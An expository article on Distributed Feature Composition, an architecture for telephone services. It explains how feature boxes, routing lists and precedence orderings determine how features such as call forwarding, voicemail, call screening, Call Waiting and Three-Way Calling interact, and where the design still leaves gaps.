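# Distributed Feature Composition and Architectures That Prevent Feature Interactions by Construction

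## Why features that work alone fail together

Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) is an architecture for building telephone services out of separate, optional parts. The British computer scientist Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, conceived it in December 1996, according to AT&T's *Distributed Feature Composition*. They were responding to a problem telephone engineers had recognised since the early 1980s, that features that work correctly alone can misbehave when customers use several. DFC limits how the parts can affect one another, so that some of these failures cannot occur whichever parts an engineer combines. It excludes those failures "by construction", meaning that the rules for building and joining parts prevent them, so nobody has to check the finished combination for them.

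Suppose Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, the network forwards the call to Carol, and Carol's phone rings because the system does not apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives this case first in a long list. Call Forwarding did what Bob asked, and Do Not Disturb works whenever someone dials Carol directly, so an engineer who tested each feature alone would pass both.

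Zave defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. Many features are optional, and customers subscribe to the ones they need. A feature interaction is any way in which one feature modifies or influences another in defining what the whole system does. When engineers organise the description of a system by features, it tends to take this form:

B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …

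B describes the base service, which in telephony is a plain conversation between two people. Each F is a feature module. The plus sign stands for a composition operator, the rule for combining separate modules into one system, and most of the difficulty comes from this operator. Unlike addition of numbers, composition may give different results when the modules are combined in a different order or grouped differently. Some operators also produce contradictions or leave cases undefined.

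Bob and Carol's problem also comes from the operator. Neither module specifies whether Carol's features apply to a call that Alice dialled to Bob. If the operator had always invoked the features of the forwarded-to address, Do Not Disturb would have intercepted the call. That would also be a feature interaction, but a wanted one, and Zave's later talk *From Architecture to Requirements* lists it among the things a telephony architecture should provide automatically.

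Feature interactions are best studied in telephone systems, but Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) pointed out in their review, *Feature interaction*, that the same problem can arise wherever people expect independently written software to work together. The question now also arises in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world outside it. Some of these proposals call for libraries of world-model components written by many people, and a component that is accurate by itself may still give misleading results when combined with others.

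### How many combinations there are

A system with n optional features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, any of which might interact.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

A team could check every combination of features in a ten-feature system. With a hundred features, a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years. According to Atlee's *Feature Interactions* (2011), telephone systems have more than a thousand features each, and a thousand features make 499,500 pairs.

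A fault that needs all ten features of a ten-feature program appears in only one of its 1,024 configurations. *Detecting Performance-Relevant Changes in Configurable Software Systems* (2025) used such a fault as a hard test for a detection tool. Most known faults need far fewer features. *WIFI*, a talk by Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) on what counts as a feature interaction, reproduced a 2018 result by Abal and colleagues, who had collected bugs of this kind from Linux and other large programs. Testers could have found 96% of those bugs by switching every feature on and then disabling the features one at a time, which takes no more tests than there are features.

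That is a serious objection to arguments based on exponential growth alone, but it has less force for telephony. A collection of known bugs probably over-represents the ones that are easy to trigger. Linux maintainers can build and run any configuration they like, whereas Bob's features and Carol's may come from different companies. The failure also needs both subscribers and a third person to call. Calder and colleagues noted that interactions can arise at any point during a call, so the number of features understates the number of situations in which they can interact.

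### Interaction as the price of modularity

Zave argues that feature interaction is an "inevitable by-product of modularity", and complains that most of the literature assumes a good design has no interactions. Feature modules are attractive because an engineer can write one without mentioning the others. But if two of them apply to the same event, something outside both has to determine what happens, and this will change what at least one of them does.

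Her example concerns busy treatments, the features that handle a call to a busy line, such as by forwarding it, retrying it later, or offering voicemail. Suppose an engineer specifies each treatment by giving an action, an enabling condition and a priority, and the composition operator carries out only the action of the highest-priority treatment whose condition holds. Voicemail has condition E1, and forwarding has condition E2 and a higher priority. When both conditions hold, the system forwards the call and voicemail does nothing, although it should act according to its description alone. This is a feature interaction by the definition above, even though the designer intended it.

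Without the operator, the designer has to get the same behaviour by hand. To add forwarding to a system that already has voicemail, the designer must edit the voicemail module to change its condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2". If a retry feature with condition E3 is added later and outranks both, voicemail needs "E1 and not E2 and not E3", and forwarding needs "E2 and not E3". With ten treatments, the lowest-ranked needs nine exceptions, the next needs eight, and so on down to none, for a total of 45. Each exception also contains a condition from another module, whose owner may not be willing to disclose it.

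Atlee (2015), in *Feature Modularity*, listed a special case for every pair of features, every triple, and so on up to all n together, and concluded that aiming for perfect resolution does not scale. For busy treatments at least, the priority operator replaces all these special cases with one number per feature. Someone still has to choose those numbers, for example by deciding that forwarding should outrank voicemail, and may choose badly.

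Whether a feature interaction is bad often depends on the circumstances. Zave asks what should happen to a call for Alice when Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should follow him there. If Bob is on holiday, Alice has borrowed his office and Carol is Bob's secretary, they should not go on to Carol. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell whether the interaction is bad by inspecting the features alone, and also needs to know what Alice and Bob intended when they forwarded their calls.

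### Detect, resolve or restrict

Engineers have tried to detect bad interactions before release, resolve them while the system runs, and restrict by design how features can affect one another.

Detection attracted the most research. Calder and colleagues counted about four publications on formal methods, which describe features in exact mathematical language that a program can analyse, for every two on software engineering and one on run-time techniques. By a common test, two features interact if feature F1 alone satisfies a property Φ1 and feature F2 alone satisfies a property Φ2, but F1 and F2 together fail to satisfy both properties. Call Waiting, which announces a second call to someone already talking, and Call Forwarding When Busy, which sends that call elsewhere, interact by this test because the system cannot do both with the same call.

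In nearly all of these analyses, the number of combinations grew too large to check in full, so many researchers examined only selected behaviours. They also tested mostly on interactions they already knew about. On whether the field had made significant advances, Calder and colleagues gave "we have failed thus far" as the pessimistic answer, but they credited formal methods with a much better understanding of the problem.

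Velthuijsen argued in 1995 that adding features is non-monotonic, meaning a statement that was true of the system before the addition may be false afterwards. Atlee gives the example of freephone numbers, which meant that "the caller pays" was no longer always true. A checker that detects interactions by requiring old statements to stay true will report the purpose of such a feature as a fault. The test with Φ1 and Φ2 has the same weakness, because it flags the two busy treatments, whose interaction everybody wants.

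Run-time resolution can work without access to the features' design documents, a great advantage in a market where competing companies keep their features secret. Marples and Magill built a feature manager, a program that monitors the call and detects an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It tries out the possible resolutions, undoing each as it goes, and picks one by a simple order of precedence. But the manager must choose immediately and with little information, and many run-time schemes simply end the call. Calder and colleagues partly defend this, observing that losing a single call matters little and that a cleverer resolution might only confuse the callers. That defence is reasonable for telephones but weak for any system that cannot safely stop halfway.

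Jackson and Zave chose restriction over detection. Zave recalls that in the mid-1990s no progress on telecommunication requirements seemed possible, and that the organisation behind one large telephone switch was producing one line of code per meeting. The networks had grown piece by piece since the 1960s, their users had conflicting goals, and nobody had written down what should hold for the system as a whole. Detecting interactions requires such a statement to check against. In a 2001 paper that Atlee quotes, Zave said she could not think of "a single interesting assertion" that would be true of a system with all the features of the public telephone network. Zave wrote that specifying how every feature interacts with every other is "exactly the chore that feature-orientation was meant to avoid".

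An architecture's rules determine what a combination of features will do, even before anyone has agreed on what all combinations should do. Zave concluded that architecture must sometimes come before requirements. Engineers can then at least say precisely what a given set of features does and debate whether that behavior is desirable.

One objection is that a definite outcome may still be a bad one. Atlee (2014), in an earlier talk also called *Feature Modularity*, made this point about systems that settle conflicts by putting features in a fixed order. The order resolves conflicts nobody foresaw, but sometimes in a way nobody would have chosen, and each new feature may force engineers to work the order out again. Another objection is that an architecture's restrictions work only for features that follow them. Telephone networks were full of old features that did not, and Zave says she made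 most of her progress after she stopped trying to accommodate all of them. Both objections seem right as far as they go. An architecture leaves engineers some work to do, and the interesting question is how much work it removes.

### Pipes and filters

Jackson and Zave adapted pipes and filters, a much older and more general software style. A filter is a component that does one job on whatever input it receives. *Refinement of Pipe-and-Filter Architectures* (2014) defines filters as connecting only through pipes, along which they send and receive messages without waiting for one another.

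Anyone who has used the command line of a Unix or Linux computer has probably built one. Suppose a file called names.txt has three lines, Bob, Carol and Bob, and the user wants to know how many different people it lists:

`sort names.txt | uniq | wc -l`

The vertical bars are the pipes. The sort program puts the lines in order, so the two Bobs are next to each other. Then uniq drops any line that repeats the one just before it, and wc -l counts the remaining lines, giving 2. The three programs share no variables, so none of them can accidentally overwrite another's data, and a user can add a fourth program to the chain without changing the first three. This style therefore excludes one large class of interactions, those through shared memory.

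The pipeline does not exclude the remaining interactions. If uniq comes before sort, the answer becomes 3, because the Bobs are not on adjacent lines when uniq reads them. Every program still works as its manual describes. The pipeline has reduced a possible conflict to a question of order, which is progress, but someone still has to choose the right order.

In *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, Bond, Cheung and colleagues name four properties that make the parts of such a chain modular. Each part is optional. It is transparent, meaning that nobody can observe its presence when it has nothing to do. It is autonomous, meaning that it can do its job without help. It is also independent of context, meaning that it doesn't need to know what lies at the other end of its connections. The Unix example meets these conditions only in part. Given a list without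 repeats, uniq passes it on unchanged, so it is transparent. But uniq is not autonomous as a remover of all duplicates, because it depends on an earlier program to bring them together, which is why the order mattered.

Handling a telephone call in this style is also harder than processing a list of names. Data runs through the Unix chain in one direction, and the user types out the chain in advance. In a call, signals travel both ways, and a new one can start at either end, as when somebody hangs up, or in the middle, as when a feature times out waiting for an answer. Nobody types out the chain for a call, so DFC needs rules for assembling it each time.

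## Busy lines: how the 1998 architecture routes a call

Jackson and Zave published DFC in October 1998, in a journal article that Zave's website lists as the original DFC paper. They had applied for a patent that March, and the patent, *Telecommunications network system and method* (Jackson and Zave, 2000), describes the design in enough detail to follow a call message by message.

Each telephone has a line interface box, a program that translates between the signals on the customer's wire and the network's internal messages. Feature boxes sit between the caller's line box and the callee's. Each feature box is an independent process that provides one feature or part of one. Neighbouring boxes communicate through an internal call, a plain two-party connection with no features of its own. An internal call has a two-way voice channel and a separate signalling channel in each direction. Two telephones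 with two feature boxes between them need three internal calls. The graph of boxes and internal calls that serves customers at a given moment is called a usage.

A box starts an internal call by sending a setup message to the router, the part of the network that chooses the box at the other end. The chosen box replies `reserve` if it has a free port (a socket for one internal call) and `quickbusy` if it has none. After a `reserve`, the network joins the voice channel. The two boxes can then exchange status messages such as `alerting` (the far telephone is ringing), `answered` and `busy` until one of them closes the call. These messages are out-of-band signals, which travel on the signalling channels instead of the voice channel, and a box that receives one can pass it on or absorb it. Jackson and Zave checked the rules for internal calls with Spin, a program that explores the different orders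 in which messages can arrive.

### The routing list

A setup message has six fields. The source field holds the caller's number, the dialled field holds the keys the caller pressed, and the target field holds the number the call should reach. The route field holds the routing list, which names the types of box the call has yet to reach. The last two fields, a command and its modifier, determine whether the router builds a new list, changes part of the old one or leaves it alone. A caller's line box fills in the source, the keys pressed and the command `new`, and leaves the target and route empty.

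When the router receives this first message, it tries to derive a target from the dialled string. An ordinary telephone number is its own target. A speed-dialling code or a freephone number has no target yet, so the field stays empty until some feature fills it. The router then builds the routing list from three zones, always in the same order:

- the source zone, with the features that the caller's number subscribes to for this purpose;
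- the dialled zone, with features that the string itself triggers, such as collect calling for strings that begin with 0;
- the target zone, with the features that the target number subscribes to for this purpose.

Some features are compulsory, and the network treats every customer as a subscriber to them. One example is Emergency Break-In, which lets a fire department reach a line that is already in use.

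A relation called boxPrec, short for box precedence, orders the boxes within a zone. An entry ((f1, z1), (f2, z2)) means that whenever a routing list contains a box of type f1 in zone z1 and a box of type f2 in zone z2, the f1 box comes first. Entries include the zone because one feature may serve in two zones and need a different place in each. For example, a customer's emergency box has to sit right beside the telephone so that no other feature can interfere with it. That place is the start of the source zone when the customer makes a call and the end of the target zone when the customer receives one.

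The relation has to be a partial order. It can't contain cycles, so if A comes before B and B before C, then C can't come before A. Some pairs of boxes may have no order between them.

The router removes the first entry from the list and connects the internal call to a box of that type, which receives the setup message with the shortened list. This box normally places its own internal call with a copy of the message, the router removes the next entry, and the chain grows one box at a time. Once the list is empty, the router connects the call to the line box of the target number. If no line or service has that number, the call goes to a box that handles dialling errors.

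Many features can use any spare box of the right type, which Jackson and Zave call a free box. Call Waiting needs a bound box, one that belongs permanently to a single customer's line, because a second call has to reach the box that the first call is already using. An addressable box has its own telephone number, such as one for a conference that participants dial into.

### One call, hop by hop

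Suppose Alice's number is 101, Bob's is 202 and Carol's is 303. Alice subscribes to Speed Calling, which lets her press a short code instead of a full number, and to Originating Call Screening, which blocks calls from her line to numbers on a list. Bob subscribes to two features that act when he is on the phone. Call Forwarding on Busy sends his callers to Carol, and voicemail invites them to leave a message. Engineers have put Speed Calling before screening and, for now, voicemail before forwarding. Bob is on the phone when Alice presses 7, her code for him.

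| Internal call | Placed by | Target field | Routing list when the router starts on it | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's line box | empty | Speed Calling, screening | Speed Calling |
| 2 | Speed Calling | 202 | screening, voicemail, forwarding | screening |
| 3 | screening | 202 | voicemail, forwarding | voicemail |
| 4 | voicemail | 202 | forwarding | forwarding |
| 5 | forwarding | 202 | empty | Bob's line box |

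The first list has no target zone because the router can't translate the string "7" into a phone number. The Speed Calling box looks up 7 in Alice's private table and writes 202 into the target field of its outgoing message. It also sets the command to `update` and the modifier to the target zone. The router then recomputes the target zone and keeps the rest of the list, which adds Bob's two features. The next three boxes send the command `continue`, which leaves the list as it is. The dialled field still holds 7 throughout.

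The fifth internal call fails. A line box has only one port, and Bob's conversation occupies his, so his line box replies `quickbusy` to the forwarding box that placed the call. The forwarding box looks up the number Bob has chosen for busy periods, 303, and places a new internal call towards Carol. It sends no busy signal back along the chain, so the voicemail box, which is one step further from Bob's telephone, stays transparent.

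If the engineers reverse the entry in boxPrec so that forwarding comes before voicemail, the voicemail box places the last internal call and receives the refusal. It answers Alice and invites her to leave a message. The forwarding box receives no busy signal, so Carol's telephone does not ring.

Neither feature's program has changed, and neither contains an exception for the other. A box's position in the chain determines its priority, as a number did in Zave's scheme for busy treatments.

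The order with forwarding nearer to Bob's line is better, though. An engineer can program the forwarding box to pass on a second busy signal if Carol is busy too, so that the voicemail box receives it and takes a message. When voicemail is nearer to the line, it answers every time Bob is busy, so Bob pays for Call Forwarding on Busy but can't use it. DFC gives a definite outcome in both cases, but someone has to work out which order is sensible, and doing so for hundreds of features is a large problem.

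A busy signal travels from Bob's telephone towards Alice's, so the last feature box on the list receives it first and takes priority over the boxes that come before it. A setup message travels the other way, so the first box on the list can divert the call before the router has connected any of the others.

### Forwarding to someone with features of her own

The second case arises with Call Forwarding Always, which forwards every call whether or not the line is busy. Bob was using this feature in the earlier example, when Alice's call rang Carol's telephone despite Do Not Disturb.

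In DFC the forwarding box changes the target field from 202 to 303 and sends the message on with the command `update` for the target zone. The router replaces the rest of Bob's target zone with Carol's. Her Do Not Disturb box is now on the list and intercepts the call. The programmers of the two features didn't need to know about each other. The forwarding box has no list of Carol's features. The router reads the new number from the target field but has no access to Bob's stored forwarding number, because Jackson and Zave keep it away from all operational data, their term for the settings and records that features use while they run.

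The source field still holds 101, so Carol's features treat the call as one from Alice. Zave's later rules for changing addresses also cover features that alter this field.

Because the router replaces the rest of Bob's target zone, forwarding also removes any of Bob's features that come after the forwarding box, while those before it stay in the chain. If Bob's voicemail comes after the forwarding box and nobody answers at Carol's end, Bob's voicemail can't take a message. Zave lists forwarding that disables voicemail among the interactions that might go wrong. The step that repaired one bad interaction can therefore cause another unless the engineers order the features carefully.

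The repair also depends on the forwarding box sending `update`, since Carol's features join the call only if it does. If a programmer changed the target but sent `continue` by mistake, the router would keep the old list, work through the rest of Bob's features and connect the call straight to Carol's line, bypassing Do Not Disturb.

Jackson and Zave restricted `direct`, the command that explicitly skips features. When a fire department's emergency box sends `direct`, the router replaces the entire list with one entry, the emergency box on the callee's line. The command can lead only to a box that provides the same feature as the sender, on the line of a customer who subscribes to that feature, so a telemarketer's feature could not use it to get past Do Not Disturb. Jackson and Zave put no comparable restriction on `continue`, so whether Carol's features are included depends on programmers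 using the commands properly. A checking program could catch improper use by examining the forwarding box, without looking at any combination of features.

### How a child gets past call screening

Suppose Alice has barred calls to 909 from the family telephone, and her child wants to call that number. The screening box could compare Alice's list with the dialled string, the target field, or the number of the line that the call eventually reaches. Jackson and Zave describe this choice as the key decision in specifying the feature. The table shows the results when Alice's list contains only 909.

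| What the box checks | Child dials 909 | Child uses a speed code for 909 | Child dials a freephone number that leads to 909 | Child dials a friend, who forwards to 909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialled string | stopped | gets through | gets through | gets through |
| Target field | stopped | stopped if Speed Calling comes before screening | gets through | gets through |
| Line finally reached | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |

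The order of the boxes matters for the speed code. In Alice's call, the Speed Calling box replaces the code with a number before the setup message reaches the screening box. If screening came first, the message would arrive there with the code in the dialled field and an empty target, and the box would let the call through.

Reordering the boxes does not help when the friend at 404 forwards all calls to 909 for the afternoon and the child dials 404. Screening belongs to the source zone and forwarding to the target zone, and boxPrec may not put a target-zone box before a source-zone box. The setup message therefore does not yet contain 909 when it passes through Alice's screening box. Freephone numbers escape screening for a similar reason, since the box that translates them belongs to the dialled zone.

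The screening box can check which line a call finally reached because a line box includes its own number in the `alerting` and `answered` messages it sends back. The screening box can compare that number with the list and close the call if the number is barred, but by then the barred telephone is already ringing. The method also relies on every box in between passing the message back unaltered, and one of those boxes belongs to the friend who is helping the child.

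Screening also has to continue for as long as the call lasts. Jackson and Zave describe a credit-card feature that lets a caller press # and dial another number without hanging up. If the credit-card box comes after the screening box, it sends the setup message for the second call itself, and that message never passes through the screening box. The screening box can detect that the caller has reached a barred line only from the messages that come back, so it would miss this if it checked the first call and then went transparent.

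### Boxes that nobody has put in order

The engineers in the example had a boxPrec entry for voicemail and forwarding, but they may not have one for every pair. *Routing extensions for telecommunication network system and method* (Zave and Jackson, 2008), a patent for a later version of DFC, defines each zone as a sequence containing the right boxes "ordered in agreement with the partial order". Any sequence that contradicts no entry meets this definition, so two boxes without an entry between them may appear in either order. Without the entry for Bob's two features, one switch might send Alice to Carol and another might send her to voicemail, and both would be following the specification.

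Four boxes with no entries between them can appear in 4! = 24 orders. If A must come before B and C before D, 6 orders remain. The specification leaves one order only when the entries form a single chain, with A before B, B before C and C before D.

For many pairs of features, this freedom is harmless. Zimmer and Atlee (2012), in *Ordering Features by Category*, give the example of features that send charges to a billing database, where the total is the same in any order. The pairs to worry about are those that look unrelated but depend on order. In their example, Return Call records the number of an incoming call so that the customer can ring back later, and a voicemail feature answers at once when the customer does not want to be disturbed. If Return Call comes first, it records the number before the caller reaches voicemail, and both features work. If voicemail comes first, it takes the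 call and Return Call records nothing. An engineer who saw no connection between the two would have no reason to order them, and the router could then pick the sequence that disables Return Call.

One of DFC's main attractions is a definite outcome when features interact, but this holds only for pairs of features that somebody has ordered. A total order would settle every pair, but anyone adding a feature would have to place it relative to every other feature in its zone, including the many that never respond to the same signals. Jackson and Zave's partial order makes new features easier to add, though an engineer can miss an interaction and leave its outcome to chance.

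### What the rules exclude

Each of Bond and colleagues' four properties of a modular part (optional, transparent, autonomous and independent of context) has a concrete basis in DFC. Transparency is the easiest to picture, because Jackson and Zave specify a "null" feature box that has no function. It accepts an internal call on one port and places another from its second port with a copy of the setup message. It then joins the two voice channels and copies every signal that arrives on one side to the other. If the second call fails, it sends `busy` back and closes the first. A Speed Calling box is a null box that changes the call's target, and a screening box behaves like a null box until it finds a barred number.

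Boxes are optional because the router includes only those that a subscription or a dialled string requires, and because every internal call follows the same rules, whichever boxes it joins. They are autonomous because each has full control over the internal calls it places or accepts. For example, the forwarding box can abandon a failed call and start another without help from other boxes.

Boxes are independent of their context because the architecture withholds information from them. A box may copy the routing list or blank it out, but may not read it. Zave and Jackson add that a box should be unable to detect the type of box it is connected to. Otherwise, a programmer could make it treat some neighbours specially, and its behaviour would depend on which other features were present.

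These rules make one kind of interaction impossible: a feature can't overwrite another feature's variables. Only boxes that provide a feature can use that feature's operational data, so a fault in Bob's voicemail program can't corrupt his forwarding number. Boxes of the same feature can still share data, and some have to. Automatic Callback, for example, uses one box to store the number of a caller who got no answer and another to return the call.

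The later version of DFC relaxed this rule by allowing some data to belong to a customer as a whole, because a feature that chooses among Bob's office telephone, mobile and computer needs information about all of them. Zave and Jackson also noted that if several boxes tried to use the same mailbox data at once, the feature's engineers would have to add a rule for taking turns. The 1998 rules prevent one feature from overwriting another's data, but in the later version a mistake in one of Bob's features can again affect another through the data they share.

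Two boxes also can't race to act on the same out-of-band signal, with the result depending on which is faster. When Bob's line is busy, the busy signal goes to one box, and any other box can receive it only if the first passes it on. If Bob's line box instead played a busy tone on the voice channel, both boxes could detect it at once and race to respond, so tones and speech need separate treatment.

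The rules allow a box to absorb a signal that another feature needs. When voicemail was nearer to Bob's line, it absorbed the signal that Call Forwarding on Busy needed. Under DFC, one feature can still block another, but which one gets blocked is now predictable.

Races between two different signals also remain. Caller ID shows the caller's number on the callee's telephone, and a blocking feature lets the caller hide it. The Caller ID box takes the number from the setup message. If the blocking box sent its instruction separately, as a status message, the instruction might arrive after the number was displayed. Jackson and Zave avoid the race by adding a blocking mark to the setup message, so that the number and the instruction arrive together. The designers of the two features then have to agree on what the mark means. Jackson and Zave accept that some groups of features need this kind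 of explicit cooperation and lose some modularity as a result.

The third exclusion is dependence on another feature's internals. A box has no access to its neighbour's variables, type or program, so an engineer can completely rewrite Bob's voicemail and the forwarding box will keep working, provided the new voicemail box follows the rules for internal calls and stays transparent when idle. An engineer can write the first version of a feature as though every other box in the chain were transparent.

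The transparency condition is important, but the router can't enforce it. If a programmer forgot to copy `alerting` messages through an idle voicemail box, Alice's screening box would never receive the number it needs to check, and the fault would appear in a feature whose own code was correct. The limits on who can use which data hold whatever a box's programmer does, but someone has to establish transparency for each box. This is still much less work than checking combinations, since a hundred features need about a hundred such checks, while the pairs alone would need 4,950.

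### What the design assumes away

Jackson and Zave simplify the architecture to keep the description manageable, and they argue that removing the simplifications would add detail without invalidating the architecture. The basic design gives each line exactly one number and omits the trunks that connect telephone networks. It also omits billing, multimedia services, and the process by which customers set up their subscriptions and settings. The argument is convincing for some of these simplifications. For example, letting a line have several numbers only requires allowing more than one number to lead to the same box.

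The architecture's treatment of contention, the competition for scarce resources, is harder to accept. Jackson and Zave assume that a free box of the right type is always available, although they think of boxes as containing equipment such as conference bridges and signal processors. They also assume that signalling and voice channels are always available. In their model, signalling queues are reliable and have unlimited length, and the central switch is fast enough that no call is significantly delayed.

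If two customers in a real network compete for the last conference bridge, one customer's feature makes the other's fail, even though no signal has passed between their boxes and no boxPrec entry applies to them. This is a feature interaction by the usual definition, and Zave lists conflict over a shared resource among the common causes. DFC excludes such conflicts by assumption, which is much weaker than excluding them by construction.

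The assumption can also hide faults in features. Suppose Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, and Carol forwards all hers to Bob. Each forwarding box sends `update` with the other's number as the target, the router adds the other customer's forwarding box, and the chain grows without end because nothing in the 1998 routing rules stops it. Under the assumption, this harms only Alice, who waits for an answer. In a network with a fixed number of boxes, the loop would use them up until other customers' calls began to fail.

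DFC models contention at the telephone only by having a line box with an occupied port refuse the next call. Zave and Jackson later considered a mailbox or a service agent's line that many boxes try to call at the same moment, and acknowledged that DFC's routing has no built-in way to treat the callers fairly. A caller who has been trying for ten minutes can therefore lose the line to one who first called a second ago.

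## Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling: two features that want the same signal

Suppose Bob subscribes to Call Waiting, which lets new calls reach him while he is on the phone, and Three-Way Calling, which lets him add a third person to a conversation. On an ordinary telephone, he controls both features with a flash, a quick tap on the switch that the handset presses down when he hangs up.

With Three-Way Calling, Bob flashes during a conversation with Alice to put her on hold and get a dial tone, then dials Carol. A second flash joins all three, and a third drops Carol. With Call Waiting, if Dave calls while Bob is talking to Alice, Bob hears a tone. A flash holds Alice and connects Dave, and each later flash swaps the two. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) lists four meanings for a flash: get a dial tone, add a new party, switch calls, and drop the last party added. With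 Dave waiting, Bob might flash to answer Dave or to add Carol, and the switch can't distinguish the two.

Griffeth, who worked at the telephone research company Bellcore, reported that the network's software usually deactivated one of the features to avoid the ambiguity, and that customers had to learn the rule. An editor's note quoted in Varney's *Call Waiting/Three Way Together* (1994) describes phone companies blocking Call Waiting for the short period when a flash might either accept a new caller or join the other two. CenturyLink, an American carrier, goes further and turns Call Waiting off for the whole of a three-way call. The problem persisted after the old switches, since Cisco's *System Description Release 4.4* (2007), a manual for equipment that runs telephone services in software, has sections on "feature inhibition" and on the interactions of both features.

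Users can also send a flash by accident. When someone in Griffeth's household hung up on voicemail too briefly, the software treated this as a flash and put the voicemail on hold. When the next call ended, the telephone rang and played the voicemail menu. In 1998 Pacific Bell added three-way calling to 8.5 million residential lines in California, and thousands of customers then noticed strange ring-backs. *Calling Feature Is Ringing a Few Customers’ Bells*, in the Los Angeles Times, attributed most of them to the new feature. The same mistaken flash would explain them.

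### One box for the whole line

In DFC, each of these features needs a box with three ports, one to Bob's telephone and two to other people. The Call Waiting box keeps its spare port for an incoming call, and rejects any further call once both ports to other people are busy. The Three-Way Calling box uses its spare port to place a call.

Call Waiting uses a bound box, so the router sends Dave's call to the box already handling Bob's conversation with Alice. A free box would have no connection to that conversation, and Dave's call would pass through it to Bob's busy line. Three-Way Calling can use a free box because it places the extra call itself, and no later call has to reach that box.

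Jackson and Zave's 1998 paper uses three principles to work out how such boxes behave together:

- Bound boxes sit next to the customer's line.
- Nothing outside an existing usage may alter it.
- The box closer to the source of a signal has first access to it.

If a Three-Way box sat between the telephone and the Call Waiting box, the router would send both of its outgoing calls into the same Call Waiting box, and the second would occupy the port meant for a waiting caller. Placing the bound Call Waiting box next to the line avoids this. Because of the rule about existing usages, Dave's call can't insert a Call Waiting box into a conversation that has already begun. The box has to join the chain when Bob's first call is set up and stay transparent until somebody else rings. Dave's call can then connect to one of its ports.

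The rule about signals settles who gets the flash. Bob's flash starts at his telephone, so it reaches Call Waiting before Three-Way Calling.

| Situation | Effect of Bob's flash | What Bob can't do with a flash |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to Alice, nobody waiting | Call Waiting passes it on, and Three-Way Calling gives him a dial tone | Nothing is lost |
| Talking to Alice, Dave waiting | Call Waiting holds Alice and connects Dave | Add Carol to the conversation |
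| In a three-way call with Alice and Carol, Dave waiting | Call Waiting holds Alice and Carol together and connects Dave | Drop Carol |
| Talking to Dave, Alice on hold | Call Waiting swaps them | Put Alice and Dave in one conversation |

In the third situation, Alice and Carol can keep talking while Bob talks to Dave, since the Three-Way box still joins their voice channels. In the fourth, no sequence of flashes will put Alice and Dave in a conference, because their calls meet only at the Call Waiting box, which switches between callers and never mixes them. Griffeth noted that customers might well want this conference.

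Reversing the two boxes would leave Bob without Call Waiting. Three-Way Calling can use a flash in almost any conversation, so it would intercept Bob's flash and give him a dial tone while Dave kept waiting. The default order works better because Call Waiting uses the flash only when somebody is waiting and otherwise passes it on. As with voicemail and forwarding on a busy line, the feature that uses a signal more selectively should be nearer the signal's source.

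### When the default is wrong

CenturyLink's rule gives a three-way call priority over a waiting call, and an engineer can't implement it by ordering the boxes. If Call Waiting is nearer the telephone, Dave's call can interrupt a conference, but if Three-Way Calling is nearer, Bob can't answer Dave even during an ordinary conversation. The Call Waiting box would have to behave differently during a conference, and it can't detect one from its own connections.

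Jackson and Zave concede that when the default priority is unacceptable, the two boxes must exchange special messages. For example, the Three-Way box could send one message when it joins three people and another when the conference ends, and the Call Waiting box could refuse new callers in between. Like the blocking mark for Caller ID, this weakens modularity, because the designer of Call Waiting now has to allow for messages from one particular feature. If Bob switched to another company's Three-Way Calling and its box didn't send those messages, Dave's calls would start interrupting conferences again.

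They argue that any architecture would face the same difficulty, since the desired behaviours conflict. They are right about the need for coordination, because the choice of how to handle the signal depends on what both features are doing. Information about one feature therefore has to reach either the other or a program that manages both.

A designer could put that information in a shared description of the call, with each feature as a set of rules that read and change it. Zave (2013) argues in *Mid-Call, Multi-Party, and Multi-Device Telecommunication Features and Their Interactions*, a patent application filed in 2011, that such schemes have had little effect on practice. Under such a scheme, any two features share the state of the entire call, which can become arbitrarily complicated as engineers add features. Neighbouring DFC boxes share only the internal calls between them. A special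 message therefore reduces modularity somewhat, but probably less than a shared description would.

The defence is weaker if it implies that the conflict was unavoidable. Bob's two wishes conflict because his telephone has only one signal for both. Separate buttons for "answer" and "add a person" would let him choose, and neither feature would need priority. Zave's FAQ lists eight common causes of feature interaction, and overloaded signals are the only one that internet telephony eases.

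Even with buttons, the two boxes would still group calls differently. Zave's patent application describes a subscriber with one incoming and three outgoing calls, whose separate Call Waiting and Three-Way boxes form a tree. The subscriber can combine calls into a conference only if they are on the same branch. Zave considers this a good design for anyone who wants calls grouped that way. If all calls should be equal, Zave advises building one "multi-party" feature that does both jobs, as smartphones typically have.

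Combining the features in one box is a sensible solution, but it gives up building every feature separately. The designer must still resolve the conflict between waiting and joining, but can do so inside that box without special messages. Customers can no longer combine one company's Call Waiting with another's conferencing.

### Taking a call to another telephone

Mid-Call Move lets Bob transfer a conversation from one telephone to another without hanging up. The order of the boxes still matters here, even though no two features compete for a signal.

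Suppose Bob has Alice on the line and Carol on hold. If the Move box is nearer to his telephone than the Call Waiting box, it handles the connection that both callers share, so Bob can move at any time and keep both callers. If the Call Waiting box is nearer, the Move box is on only one caller's branch. The system must then either forbid a move while Bob has two callers, or move the one he is talking to and drop the other.

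Most people would probably prefer to keep both calls. But suppose Bob is moving Alice's call to a speakerphone in a meeting room while Carol is holding to discuss his medical results. He might rather lose Carol's call than have it follow him into the room. Zave counts this among the interactions where the correct behaviour is simply what people want, and says engineers have to choose that behaviour and then coordinate the features to produce it.

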